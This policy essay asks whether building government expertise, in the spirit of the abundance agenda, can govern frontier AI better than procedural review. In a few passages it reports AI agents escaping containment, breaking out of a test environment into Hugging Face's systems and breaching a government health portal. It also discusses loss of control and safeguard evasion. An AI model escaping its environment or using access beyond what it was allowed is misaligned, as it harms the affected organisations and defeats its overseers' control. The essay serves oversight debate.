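# State capacity as a way to govern frontier AI

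## State capacity, the abundance agenda and the oversight of frontier AI

State capacity is a government's ability to do what it sets out to do, through its staff, money, information and legal authority. Political scientists have long used the term to explain why some states can collect taxes, run schools and hold territory while others struggle. It has recently entered American politics too. A loose movement of writers, policy analysts and officeholders blames shortages of housing, energy and transport partly on a government that has lost the ability to act. Its programme, the abundance agenda, calls for fewer obstacles to building and a more competent government. People now make the same argument in debates on artificial intelligence. Private companies release more capable AI models every few months, and governments have to decide who will examine them, how long that may take and what happens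 if the examiners find something dangerous.

### What state capacity consists of

Jennifer Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, defines state capacity simply as a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. She writes on government technology at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, and has in mind the laws that Congress passes but agencies fail to carry out.

In *State Capacity as Power*, the political scientists Lindvall and Teorell (2016) define state capacity as the strength of the causal link between the policies a government adopts and the outcomes it intends. A high-capacity state is more likely to achieve the intended outcome than a low-capacity state that adopts the same policy. They wanted a stricter definition because loose ones tend to be circular. A scholar sees a state that grew rich, calls it capable, and then explains its wealth by its capability.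 Their definition is useful for AI because it compares states with the same policy. Two countries could pass identical laws on testing new models and get very different amounts of safety from them.

Nobody can observe a causal link of this kind directly, so Lindvall and Teorell look to the resources that strengthen it, namely revenue, human capital (the government's workforce) and information. The workforce takes the longest to build, since a state cannot quickly create good administrative institutions from scratch, however much it spends. AI oversight also needs legal authority. An agency with money, experts and good information can only request access to a company's model unless a statute lets it require access.

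A government can have some of these resources and lack others, as the United States did in 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that works on innovation policy, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 marked a jump in AI's ability to carry out large cyberattacks on its own. Weeks after Mythos was released, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to it. Washington lacked specialists and information. Companies keep much of what they know about their best models secret from competitors, and the briefings that policymakers did get were infrequent and, in IFP's words, "high-level and sanitized". Money was hardly the constraint for the government as a whole, since IFP estimates that a fully equipped federal testing centre would cost a little less per year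 than one hour of the Department of War's budget.

Legal authority over frontier AI was patchy. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a memo on existing statutes that officials might stretch to cover frontier AI. These include the Communications Act of 1934 and the Atomic Energy Act, which LawAI considers among the less promising candidates. The Civitas Institute, a conservative research centre, says the government cannot make vetting mandatory unless Congress passes a new law.

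Lindvall and Teorell distinguish state capacity from the rules that restrain it. They draw one arrow from the state to society, for how far the state can get people to do things, and another from society to the state, for how far people control the state. On their account, a free society can have a strong state if people's control over it is about as strong. They borrow an example from *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Red Queen's power to order a beheading is separate from her ability to hunt Alice down. Applied to AI, this means that an agency could become much better at testing models without becoming less answerable to Congress, the courts or the public. Much of the disagreement is about whether capacity and accountability can be separated so easily in practice.

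### The abundance agenda

Derek Thompson, then a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, introduced the phrase "abundance agenda" in a January 2022 essay offering a "simple plan to solve all of America's problems", which he discussed that month in WBUR's *Is abundance the answer to America's problems?* (2022). He was responding to the pandemic, and later recalled shortages of masks, then tests, then vaccines, then cars and baby formula, and leaders who complained too much and invented too little. Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* had made much the same case in a column four months before the essay. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, in *Book review*, readers and the two journalists quickly saw the two arguments as one idea. Klein and Thompson then wrote the book *Abundance* together, published in March 2025. Thompson told Publishers Weekly, in *A Path Forward for Liberals*, that he had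 at first been thinking mainly of medical supplies, housing and energy, and came to apply the idea to science and technology generally.

Klein and Thompson complain that American liberals prize process over results. The Week's *The 'abundance' agenda* relays their two favourite cases. In 2021 Congress set aside $42 billion to bring broadband to rural America, and three years later the programme had not connected a single household, partly because states that took the money had to ensure that providers planned for climate change, hired locally and reached out to unionized workers. When a bridge collapsed on a major Pennsylvania highway in 2023, Governor Josh Shapiro declared an emergency, skipped the months of planning, consultation and review that the law normally requires, and reopened the road in twelve days. The bridge is an easier case than frontier AI, because everyone agreed on what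 the finished work should look like, and no such agreement exists about a safe AI model.

The political scientist Steven Teles (2025), in *Varieties of Abundance*, names two obstacles that all versions of the abundance movement want to clear. The first is the power of established interests to block newcomers, as when homeowners stop new housing or doctors use licensing rules to keep out competition. The second is a government that can no longer manage complex tasks competently and decisively. Teles's remedy for the second is to "deregulate government" by giving agencies, now bound by detailed procedures, the discretion to decide cases on expert judgement. He admits that this leaves agencies open to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests it is supposed to regulate, but answers that needless procedure "virtually guarantees" capture.

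People who like one half of the abundance agenda, removing obstacles or building up the state, often dislike the other. Klein has said that the book is about making the state "more, not less, powerful", as quoted in Current Affairs' *Abandon "Abundance"*. In *Two Cheers for Abundance* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the attack on red tape but rejected the further step of building up the state. The split hardly shows on housing, because a city doesn't need a larger staff to repeal a zoning rule. On AI the two halves conflict, because removing obstacles suggests lighter duties for the companies that build models, while a more able government suggests a bigger agency with the right to inspect them.

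Teles sorts the movement into six camps, from a "Red Plenty" of public investment and strong unions to a "Dark Abundance" close to the technology wing of the Trump coalition, with Klein and Thompson among the liberals in between, so it has no shared position on AI. The New Republic's critical article *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* traces much of the movement's funding to people with ties to Silicon Valley and notes that wealth from AI powers the future imagined in the opening pages of Klein and Thompson's book. It also reports that Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the movement's 2025 conference, recalled answering a question about its position on AI with "We want nothing to do with that." By September 2026, Pethokoukis (2026) was objecting, in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, to calls within the movement for a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI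 that far exceeds human ability. After the midterm elections that November, Reason's *Death of the abundance agenda?* (2026) declared a "fatal blow" to the idea that Democrats must embrace growth to win. That may be right about the electoral strategy, but it has little bearing on whether skilled officials can oversee AI well.

### Checking the paperwork and testing the model

Procedural review is oversight by prescribed steps, such as filings, consultations, impact statements and challenges in court. Capacity-based oversight relies more on expert officials who have access to the models and room to use their own judgement.

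The European Union's AI Act contains a clear case of procedural review. Article 55 obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them. An official enforcing this duty checks whether an event met the legal definition and whether the company reported it. The duty "hinges on one definition", in the words of a section title in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, and that definition is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it reported the June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. An office that depends on companies' reports learns of a harm when the company decides that it counts. Such definitions can also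 take years to settle. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's comment on a proposed framework for AI law, notes that four years after a 2022 American statute on reporting cyber incidents, nobody has settled which incidents are "critical" enough to report.

An agency can have its own staff test a model before its public release by trying to make it do dangerous things. According to IFP, this takes more than running a standard exam because a model's performance depends on the tools and software around it. Evaluators have to experiment to find the setup that brings out the most it can do, a process called elicitation. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, found the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed. Officials who test models this way can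 discover dangers that no form covers.

Anyone checking a file can see that a report is missing, but the reliability of a test result depends on the skill of the testers. A weak team with excellent access could pass a dangerous model in good faith. Real systems combine paperwork checks with testing, so they share this weakness. The framework on which the Institute for Security and Technology commented would require a government evaluation before every frontier release, but the evaluator would work under a deadline and could not stop the release. The institute concluded that such a gate "binds in proportion to" the agency's capacity. A legal duty to be tested therefore achieves little if the testers cannot keep up.

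### Frontier models and the risks that officials test for

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were frontier models when they appeared, but within a year or so a successor, or a cheap model that anyone can download, may match them. An agency therefore has to keep learning about new models, and tests that suit one generation may be too easy for the next.

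Most of the worry concerns four kinds of catastrophe.

The nearest danger is cyberattack, in which a model finds and exploits software flaws at a scale that used to take teams of skilled people. IFP recounts that after the Mythos release the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives into an impromptu meeting, which suggests how seriously officials took the danger. Biological weapons come next. LawAI describes the fear that a model could help terrorist groups or hostile states acquire biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Evaluators use "uplift" to mean the extra ability a model gives a would-be attacker beyond what that person could already do with a search engine and a textbook.

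Loss of control means an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and people cannot correct or stop it. Nothing on that scale has happened, but there have been smaller cases, such as the Australian breach, in which an OpenAI agent got into a government portal.

The last risk is AI that speeds up AI research. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on governing highly capable AI, describes a loop in which models with strong programming or research skills help to build better models, which then do the same. Engineers at some leading companies already report that current models write a significant majority of the code for the next generation. This is dangerous partly because abilities that regulators expected to have years to study could arrive in months, bringing the other three risks with them.

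These risks differ in when they begin. Cyberattacks and biological weapons mostly become a public danger once outsiders can use a model, so testing before release is early enough. Loss of control and runaway research can start inside the developer, with a model it has not released and may never release. A review that begins only when a company announces a launch could come too late for these two risks.

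### What an AI institute does

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them. Britain has the AI Security Institute. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign models. It became CAISSI in 2026, though the abbreviation CAISI is still common.

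IFP groups CAISI's work into four tasks: bringing experts into government, developing evaluations and standards, tracking AI progress at home and abroad, and sharing what it learns with agencies, companies and foreign partners. Policymakers want to know whether a model gives real help to someone making a bioweapon, how far American companies are ahead of Chinese ones, and whether a foreign model contains a backdoor, a hidden weakness that would make it unsafe in a power grid. An institute needs pre-release evaluation to answer the first question in time, which means testing a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before the public can use it.

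An institute of this kind mainly tests models rather than licensing them. CAISI has tested models before launch under voluntary agreements with most of the leading companies, and a commentator in the Washington Examiner welcomed it in May 2026 as an "early alert system" that spares the industry a licensing regime. Someone still needs the power to act on its warnings, and CAISI's budget has been far below what IFP thinks the job requires.

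Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recall in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that people in Washington for years assumed a trade-off between government testing and rapid AI development. The state-capacity argument challenges that assumption. If reviews are slow because the reviewers are few, poorly informed and constrained by procedure, then more reviewers with better information and fewer procedural constraints could make reviews both faster and more careful.

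Writers who apply the abundance diagnosis to AI say a more capable state could govern frontier AI, provided that the government hires real experts, gives them access to the models and lets them use their judgement. Free-market critics reply that a stronger regulator would do more harm than a weak one, because special interests would capture it and its wider discretion would slow innovation further. Defenders of procedure say that fixed steps, publicly stated reasons and courts protect people from officials as well as from companies. Their concern became much more concrete after the White House issued its executive order on frontier models in June 2026.

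## The case for expert government over procedural review

People who want expert officials to oversee frontier AI argue that a government's results depend more on what its staff can do than on how many steps they have to follow. They say each required step takes time from the few people who understand the subject, and that parties with lawyers benefit most from these steps. They also argue that AI changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules for it. There is good evidence for much of this, but nearly all of it comes from outside AI, and it supports hiring experts more strongly than giving them discretion.

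### How a sensible rule hardens

Pahlka gives the most detailed account of how steps that seem reasonable can make a government worse at its job. Her main example is FISMA, the federal law on information security. It lists about three hundred safeguards, and a competent team should pick the ones that suit its system. In practice, officials make teams apply all of them before launching anything, which adds months and sometimes years.

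A launch needs signatures from several layers of managers, most of whom cannot tell which safeguards matter for a given system. Compliance officers know that nobody will blame them for requiring an unnecessary safeguard, but that skipping one will look terrible after a breach. Any of these people can refuse to sign, so the only plan they will all approve is the full list of safeguards. The checklist then takes up time the team needed for testing, and Pahlka concludes that the law, as officials apply it, leaves systems less secure. She calls this process the "cascade of rigidity", in which each level of the hierarchy makes a flexible rule a little stricter until it leaves no room for judgement.

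She finds the same thing in hiring. In 2017 Jack Cable beat some 600 other researchers in a Pentagon contest to find security flaws. When he applied for a job with the team that ran the contest, a personnel officer who did not recognise the programming tools on his résumé turned him down. The team intervened, and the personnel office advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and try again. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials stepped in, so screening rules meant to prevent favouritism made his hiring depend on support from insiders.

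In *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, her testimony to a Senate committee, Pahlka (2024) summed up the remedy as "more people, less burden". She described how Jez Humble, a software expert who joined the government, tried to buy cloud computing, where the customer pays only for what it uses. The contracting officer could not proceed without a fixed quantity. After two hours, the officer explained that when the government orders a hundred sandbags, it gets a hundred sandbags. Humble eventually bought the service, but on worse terms than a private company would have had, and he spent most of his time in government on similar battles. An AI institute that needs extra computing power for next week's test could easily face the same problem.

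These stories support the claim that capability matters more than compliance, but they also show that hiring experts is not enough. Many of the teams working under FISMA already had skilled security people. The problem was that their managers could not judge the experts' advice and had reasons to distrust it. CAISI's testers also answer to a hierarchy that runs up to the Commerce Secretary and the White House. If none of the senior officials can understand a test report, the testers' judgement will carry as little weight as the security teams' did.

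### Who gains from another step

The agencies Pahlka describes are mostly trying to build or buy something. *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley, 2019), by a law professor at the University of Michigan, looks at agencies that regulate other people, which brings the argument closer to AI companies. An essay from the Niskanen Center includes Klein and Pahlka among the liberals who have embraced the article.

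Bagley argues that each legal requirement pulls staff away from their mission and creates a queue, because the same few managers have to approve everything. Opponents of a rule can use the delay to lobby Congress or wait for the next election. About one in three court challenges to agency action succeeds, so agencies avoid actions that might provoke a lawsuit and spend months strengthening the legal case for the ones they do take. The White House office that reviews important regulations had about four dozen staff for 415 to 831 significant actions a year, and many rules sat there long past the official time limit. 99% Invisible's *Build, Interrupted*, an episode with Klein, describes a housing development that waited more than 500 days for a preliminary review that produced only a list of the paperwork to file next.

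Bagley also argues that procedural review favors groups with money and lawyers. Anyone may comment on a proposed regulation, but a useful comment takes money and expertise. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, whose work Bagley cites, examined ninety federal rules on toxic air pollution. Industry sent 81 per cent of the comments and public interest groups sent 4 per cent, and the rules were more likely to be weakened as the number of comments grew. An agency cannot predict which comment a judge will later consider vital, so it answers them all and gives the most attention to whoever might sue. The imbalance could be worse with frontier AI, because the leading developers are few and rich and the people at risk are everyone else.

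Another figure from the same study fits less well with the case for discretion. Before the agency published its proposals, when it did not have to hear from anyone in particular, industry had 170 times as many meetings, letters and phone calls with it as public interest groups did. Bagley partly blames the courts, which strike down final rules that stray too far from the proposal, so the real bargaining happens before the proposal is published. He may be right, but expert oversight of AI would consist largely of meetings, letters and phone calls with companies, and cutting formal steps would not by itself make that contact more balanced.

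The evidence that procedure slows government is also weaker than the anecdotes suggest. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee counted federal regulations over several decades, found that agencies issued many of them fairly quickly, and concluded that rulemaking had not stalled. Bagley answers that they counted routine rules, while the complaint concerns large, contested ones, and that agencies may issue many weak rules to avoid fights over strong ones. He adds that a more complicated world should have needed more rules anyway. That last point is hard to test because nobody can observe what government would have done with fewer procedures. Bagley himself says that good evidence on the effects of most procedures is missing and that legally required procedures bring benefits. He wants people to judge each procedure by its results.

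Some procedures give government experts information they could not get on their own. The Biden administration proposed one that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and security measures to the Commerce Department. *Radical Optionality*, by the lawyers Winter and Bullock, estimates the burden at about five companies each sending one email every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the details. The proposal died after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Bagley's criticism applies to steps that officials must carry out and then defend in court, but much less to rules that make companies share what they know.

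### Rules that age badly

Federal agencies take four years on average to make a rule through public notice and comment, according to a Government Accountability Office figure that Pahlka cites. She reckons an AI tool is out of date after four months.

Winter and Bullock use California's SB 1047 to show how quickly a number in a statute can lose its meaning. The safety bill, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best reasoning systems, and the final training run for the underlying model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Safety advice can also go out of date. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, recalls that two or three years ago safety researchers wanted developers to include alignment research in a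 model's training data, so that the model would understand what people wanted from it. The emerging view is that developers should leave it out, because it can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes, and a law that had made the old advice compulsory would now be doing harm.

Skilled officials adapt faster than statutes do, but they may still fall behind the technology. Klein raised this problem in a 2023 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, before either Britain or the United States had an AI institute. He wanted to build institutions for auditing models and staff them with talented people. But after talking to some of the auditors, he was "very far from convinced" that anyone understood the models well enough to audit them properly, and he worried that passing a weak audit would give people false reassurance. From years of covering policy, he concluded that "Policy does not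 stay ahead of exponential progress curves". Testers know a good deal more now, but the models they test have also advanced.

Congress could also write rules that go out of date more slowly by stating a goal and leaving the technical definition to an agency, which can revise it without a new law. Winter and Bullock recommend this, and say that an agency can update a definition much faster than a legislature can. That's probably true, but an American agency would normally have to put the new definition through notice and comment, which takes four years on average. The agency could keep pace with AI only if Congress also let it skip that process. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that the public would then lose one of its chances to be heard.

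### Discretion needs an agreed goal

In ChinaTalk's interview *State Capacity for the AI Era*, Pahlka said she would like Congress to tell an agency what to achieve and give it far more freedom in how to get there. She said the obstacle is that legislators often write detailed procedures because they do not agree on the outcome. One may think a health programme exists to keep people out of the emergency room and another that it exists to keep costs down, but both can vote for the rules.

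This is the most serious difficulty for the argument, and it applies especially to frontier AI. Suppose a new model gives modest and equal help to people planning cyberattacks and people defending against them. Testers can measure both effects, but they cannot determine by testing how much added danger the country should accept in return for the benefit, and members of Congress disagree about it. Watney accepts that some disputes over AI are conflicts of value that benchmarks cannot settle, and would leave those to the democratic process. If Congress gives officials discretion without settling the goal, the officials or the White House will settle it instead.

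### From the government's own software to other people's models

Pahlka's essay concerns "exclusively the use of AI within government operations". One of her examples is the Postal Service, which has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. On a literal reading of President Biden's 2023 executive order, the Postal Service might have had to let people opt out. In her Senate testimony, Pahlka left the question of constraints to AI safety experts. In *AI in government*, another Niskanen Center piece, Lewis (2026) also treats AI as a tool for agencies, and sets aside talk of existential threat as a concern with capabilities that available systems lack.

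The step from there to overseeing AI companies is therefore an inference made by others, most clearly by Watney. Watney runs public policy at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and oversees its new team on institutions for advanced AI and its Abundance and Growth Fund. In Watney's view, the institutional skills that would let officials respond quickly to a new cyber weakness would also speed up clinical trials and the approval of power lines. Watney wants a well-funded CAISI, a stronger Congress to watch the executive branch, and an independent body to investigate AI accidents. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger CAISI that would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and for deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, and would send urgent warnings directly to the President. CNAS (2025), a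 defence policy think tank, says governments need situational awareness, policy agility and incident response to deal with AI risk.

Part of Pahlka's argument applies well to frontier AI. She told the Senate that government buys software as if it were a finished object, while AI systems keep changing and need testing for as long as they are in use. A system built on one hospital's patient data can perform very differently at another hospital. An AI institute that tested a model only once, before release, would repeat the mistake. The small number of companies also helps, because a small expert team can know a handful of companies well but not thousands. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, testing by the government itself could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

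Other parts of the argument apply poorly to reviewing frontier models. When an agency adopts a tool for its own use, too much caution deprives the public of a better service, and nobody involved has a motive to hide the tool's faults. A company under review, by contrast, knows far more about its model than the official does and loses money every week it waits. In Pahlka's stories, people refuse things because they get blamed for approving them. But an official who holds up an important model will hear from the company at once, and perhaps from the White House, while one who approves a dangerous model will hear about it only if something goes wrong. Her account gives reason to expect too much caution inside the government, but little reason to expect it when the government reviews somebody else's product.

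### A vaccine and a bridge

Supporters of the abundance agenda often cite Operation Warp Speed and the repair of Pennsylvania's collapsed I-95 bridge as emergencies in which American government moved fast. Officials saved time in very different ways in the two cases, though they are often told as the same story.

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to produce a Covid-19 vaccine in months instead of years. Drug companies normally finish one stage of development before paying for the next, because most candidates fail and money spent early on factories would usually be wasted. The government took on much of that financial risk by paying for manufacturing and ordering doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies also prepared their large trials while the small early ones were still running.

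The companies still ran large trials. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 volunteers and gave half of them a placebo. Pfizer and BioNTech, which accepted a government order for doses but no development money, enrolled more than 40,000. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had said in advance that a vaccine should be at least 50 per cent effective, and it wanted at least half of the volunteers to be two months past their last dose. When the White House delayed the written version of the two-month standard, the FDA published it anyway. Both vaccines received emergency authorisation in December 2020.

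The I-95 crews saved time because the governor had suspended the ordinary rules, including those on contracts. They filled the gap with a lightweight aggregate of recycled glass, paved temporary lanes over it, and built the permanent bridge in stages while traffic ran past. Engineers already knew how to make a road that would hold, and the steps the governor skipped had little to do with checking that.

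Reviewing a new AI model is much more like testing the vaccine, because officials don't know the answer in advance. They can save time the way Warp Speed did, without testing less. Testers can work on early versions while the company is still training the model and building safeguards, and the government can arrange security clearances and computing power months ahead. Some work still has to wait until the end, because late training can add abilities that an early version lacked.

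Warp Speed had advantages that AI oversight lacks. Vaccine trials counted infections in two groups and compared the result with a published pass mark, but frontier AI has no such mark. The FDA could refuse authorisation, while CAISI can only report what it finds. The trials still missed very rare side effects, such as heart inflammation in some young men, which doctors noticed once millions of people had been vaccinated. Health officials could then change their advice, but a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

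The bridge repair is a better guide to what should happen after an AI incident. If an attacker used a model to shut down a group of hospitals, everyone would agree on what needed fixing, and a governor would be right to suspend purchasing rules to bring in help. The same reasoning would not justify suspending the tests before a release.

### Radical optionality

The most developed plan for applying state capacity to frontier AI comes from outside the abundance movement. *Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026 by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the AI law institute LawAI, recommends avoiding heavy regulation for now, building the government's regulatory ability as fast as possible, and using that ability if the evidence calls for it. Their work has reached abundance circles partly through Watney, who quotes it with approval.

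The argument has four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility within ten years of "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The second is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. The third is that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, whatever one thinks of regulation in general. The fourth is that capable institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for the technology to arrive will start too late. Winter and Bullock do not defend the first assumption, and say that others have debated it at length. The fourth is the most secure, and would be a good reason to start hiring even for someone who thinks transformative AI is unlikely.

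Winter and Bullock contrast their strategy with two alternatives, leaving AI to the market and imposing strict rules now. The market has a good record with many technologies, but hardly anyone would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to it, and Winter and Bullock think advanced AI could matter as much to armies. Strict rules now would require guessing what the technology will become, and governments have guessed badly before. In 1992 Congress passed a law to control home recording of music, and the personal computer soon made most of that law obsolete. When the evidence gives no clear answer, Winter and Bullock rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run.

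Supporters of expert government mostly propose measures that concern information. They want companies to publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details to the government in confidence, with independent auditors checking both. They want to protect employees who warn officials about a serious danger even if no law has been broken, since releasing a dangerously capable model may be legal. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, extends its special protection only to staff whose job involves catastrophic risk. They also want Congress to make CAISI permanent by law, with more money and a wider mandate. The government would help companies protect their model weights, the files that hold a trained model, from foreign spies, and would hire more experts than its present duties require.

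The word "radical" refers to the spending. Winter and Bullock think governments should be ready to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on this, because even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted would be worthwhile. Given their assumptions, the argument is hard to fault when applied to money, but a government has a limited supply of political capital. A senator who spends a year getting CAISI funded may have none left for a binding safety law. The strategy also requires very little of the companies, at least for now, and in Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, Bullock discusses the concern that it is convenient for industry. In the essay, he and Winter tell people who want tougher measures that a treaty against frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future, so they should back this plan in the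 meantime.

The strategy's weakest point is deciding when to use it, which a reader called the harder problem in reply to Bullock's (2026) summary for AI Frontiers. The essay concedes that people may not agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. Its own examples make the problem look worse, because they involve well-staffed institutions that made mistakes despite already having the data. Epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed Covid-19 as less common than flu, and the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off, even as it continued at about 25 per cent a year.

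Even officials who saw the danger in time would need the power to act on it. Winter and Bullock leave out any large expansion of emergency powers because they fear what a government might do with them, though they accept that the worst scenarios call for quick, decisive executive action. That leaves Congress, which by their count passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Klein and Watney both expect Congress to act on AI mainly after a shock. A large cyberattack would be one, but an AI system speeding up research inside a company might not cause a shock until it was too late for Congress's response to matter.

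The strategy faced an early test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all announced that AI agents had escaped containment, and in July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At an event on 24 August, Mackenzie Arnold, who leads LawAI's work on American policy, said that voluntary reports from companies "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting of incidents, with the power to investigate serious ones. Reporting was among the lightest measures in the April essay, and the government had not yet required it when the incidents occurred.

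Winter and Bullock mention a device that might help. Congress could pass an if-then rule, which takes effect without another vote when a stated event occurs. For example, if testers found that a model could carry out a certain kind of attack unaided, its developer would have to keep it off the market until the safeguards passed a test. Officials would not have to win a political fight in the middle of an emergency. But legislators would have to agree on the trigger in advance, and a company whose model was close to meeting it would have a strong incentive to dispute whether it had.

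## The case that a stronger regulator would do more harm

A company that would dispute whether an if-then rule had been triggered would also dispute an official's judgement, and it would usually know more about the model than the official. Because of this imbalance, free-market critics, who share the abundance movement's dislike of red tape, expect organised interests to steer any new power officials receive.

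### Public choice and capture

Their argument rests on public choice theory, a branch of economics that assumes people in government pursue their own ends much as people in markets do. A regulator may want a bigger budget, a quiet life or a later job in the industry. A rule worth $100 million to one company will get that company's full attention, while 300 million people who each lose about 33 cents will hardly notice it. Regulatory capture can therefore happen without bribery, because officials hear from one side nearly every day.

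The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) relied on this theory in its January 2026 essay on technology policy, and complained that *Abundance* largely ignores it. AEI worries about "regulatory czars", powerful officials with few rules to follow, because anyone who wins one over gains a great deal. It would limit discretion with predictable rules and clear property rights. Its account of the federal broadband programme suggests how tempting discretion is. The Trump administration removed the Biden-era conditions on the grants, for an estimated saving of $21 billion, and then threatened to attach its own conditions about AI regulation.

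Matt Zwolinski, a political philosopher at the University of San Diego, makes a fuller case in a book review for Econlib. He is also a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, where Pahlka works, and he likes much of the abundance programme. But he is shocked that the book never mentions cronyism or rent-seeking, economists' term for spending money to win favours from government instead of producing something. He opens with Vera Coking, a homeowner in Atlantic City. In 1993 Donald Trump, then a casino developer, wanted her land for a limousine car park. When she refused to sell, he turned to a state agency that could force her out. She kept the house with the help of a public interest law firm.

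Zwolinski argues that the bigger the prize an agency can hand out, the harder well-connected people will compete for it. This applies strongly to frontier AI, since an agency that could hold back a model worth billions would be among the most heavily lobbied offices in Washington. He also argues that private mistakes tend to be small and to end when the firm fails, while a failed government programme survives because some group still profits from it. This second argument is much less convincing for frontier AI, because a company that released a model able to help build a biological weapon could cause enormous harm that its bankruptcy would not undo.

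### Frazier's presumption and the state laws

Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, applied the abundance argument to AI in two essays in 2025. *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish* (Frazier, 2025) describes an imagined shortage of advanced chips from 2028 to 2031. In this scenario, Congress sets aside more than $750 billion for chip production but requires a board drawn from five agencies to approve each project unanimously, and by 2031 only $50 billion has been paid out. Frazier's remedies include publicly owned computing power, public data banks and faster permits for the power plants that data centres need. He accepts an active state when it supplies what developers lack.

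In *From Paralysis to Progress*, Frazier proposed a "strong presumption of procedure-induced paralysis", under which lawmakers should expect audits, reporting duties and new oversight bodies to add up until they severely slow AI development. Start-ups would suffer most because they cannot afford compliance staff. Frazier concedes that governments often lack the expertise to run such systems, and cites California's trouble in getting its consumer privacy agency fully working. He sees this as a reason to legislate less, whereas Pahlka would see a reason to hire. Frazier's evidence comes mostly from housing, rail and environmental reviews, where the main harm from a mistake is usually delay or a bad building.

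He criticised measures in three states. New York's legislature passed one of them, the RAISE Act on frontier AI safety, in June 2025. The original bill would have made large developers hire outside auditors, but that requirement was dropped, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, she complained that the act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

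New York did keep reporting duties and a new oversight body. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and normally send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These large developers pay for DIGIT, the office that receives all this. Its first full-time hire was a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November, Governor Hochul launched a state initiative for independent safety testing (PYMNTS, *New York Launches AI Safety Center Ahead of RAISE Act Deadline*, 2026).

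Colorado went further in Frazier's direction. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that make important decisions about people, such as hiring decisions. Legislators replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new version drops the general duty of care and annual impact assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It is due to take effect in January 2027, though a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

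Frazier does not name the Vermont bill he had in mind. Since 2022, Vermont has had an AI division that deals with the state government's own use of the technology. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to creating oversight and safety standards* (2025) would have had that division review companies' safety assessments, but the bill died after being referred to committee.

Frazier could fairly see these retreats as good sense, but public choice theory suggests another explanation, at least for New York. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) described the governor's proposal as a complete rewrite and reported the accusation that it served wealthy AI developers. If that is right, companies got much of what they wanted from elected politicians before the regulator had any staff to capture, and limiting the agency's powers would not have prevented it.

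### Standards and deadlines still need reviewers

AEI names four tools that it prefers to a more capable state. Performance standards set the result a company must achieve and let it choose the method. Sunset clauses force Congress to reconsider a rule periodically. Time limits, or "shot clocks", restrict how long an agency can take to decide on a permit. Liability replaces precautionary rules by making a company pay for harm after it happens.

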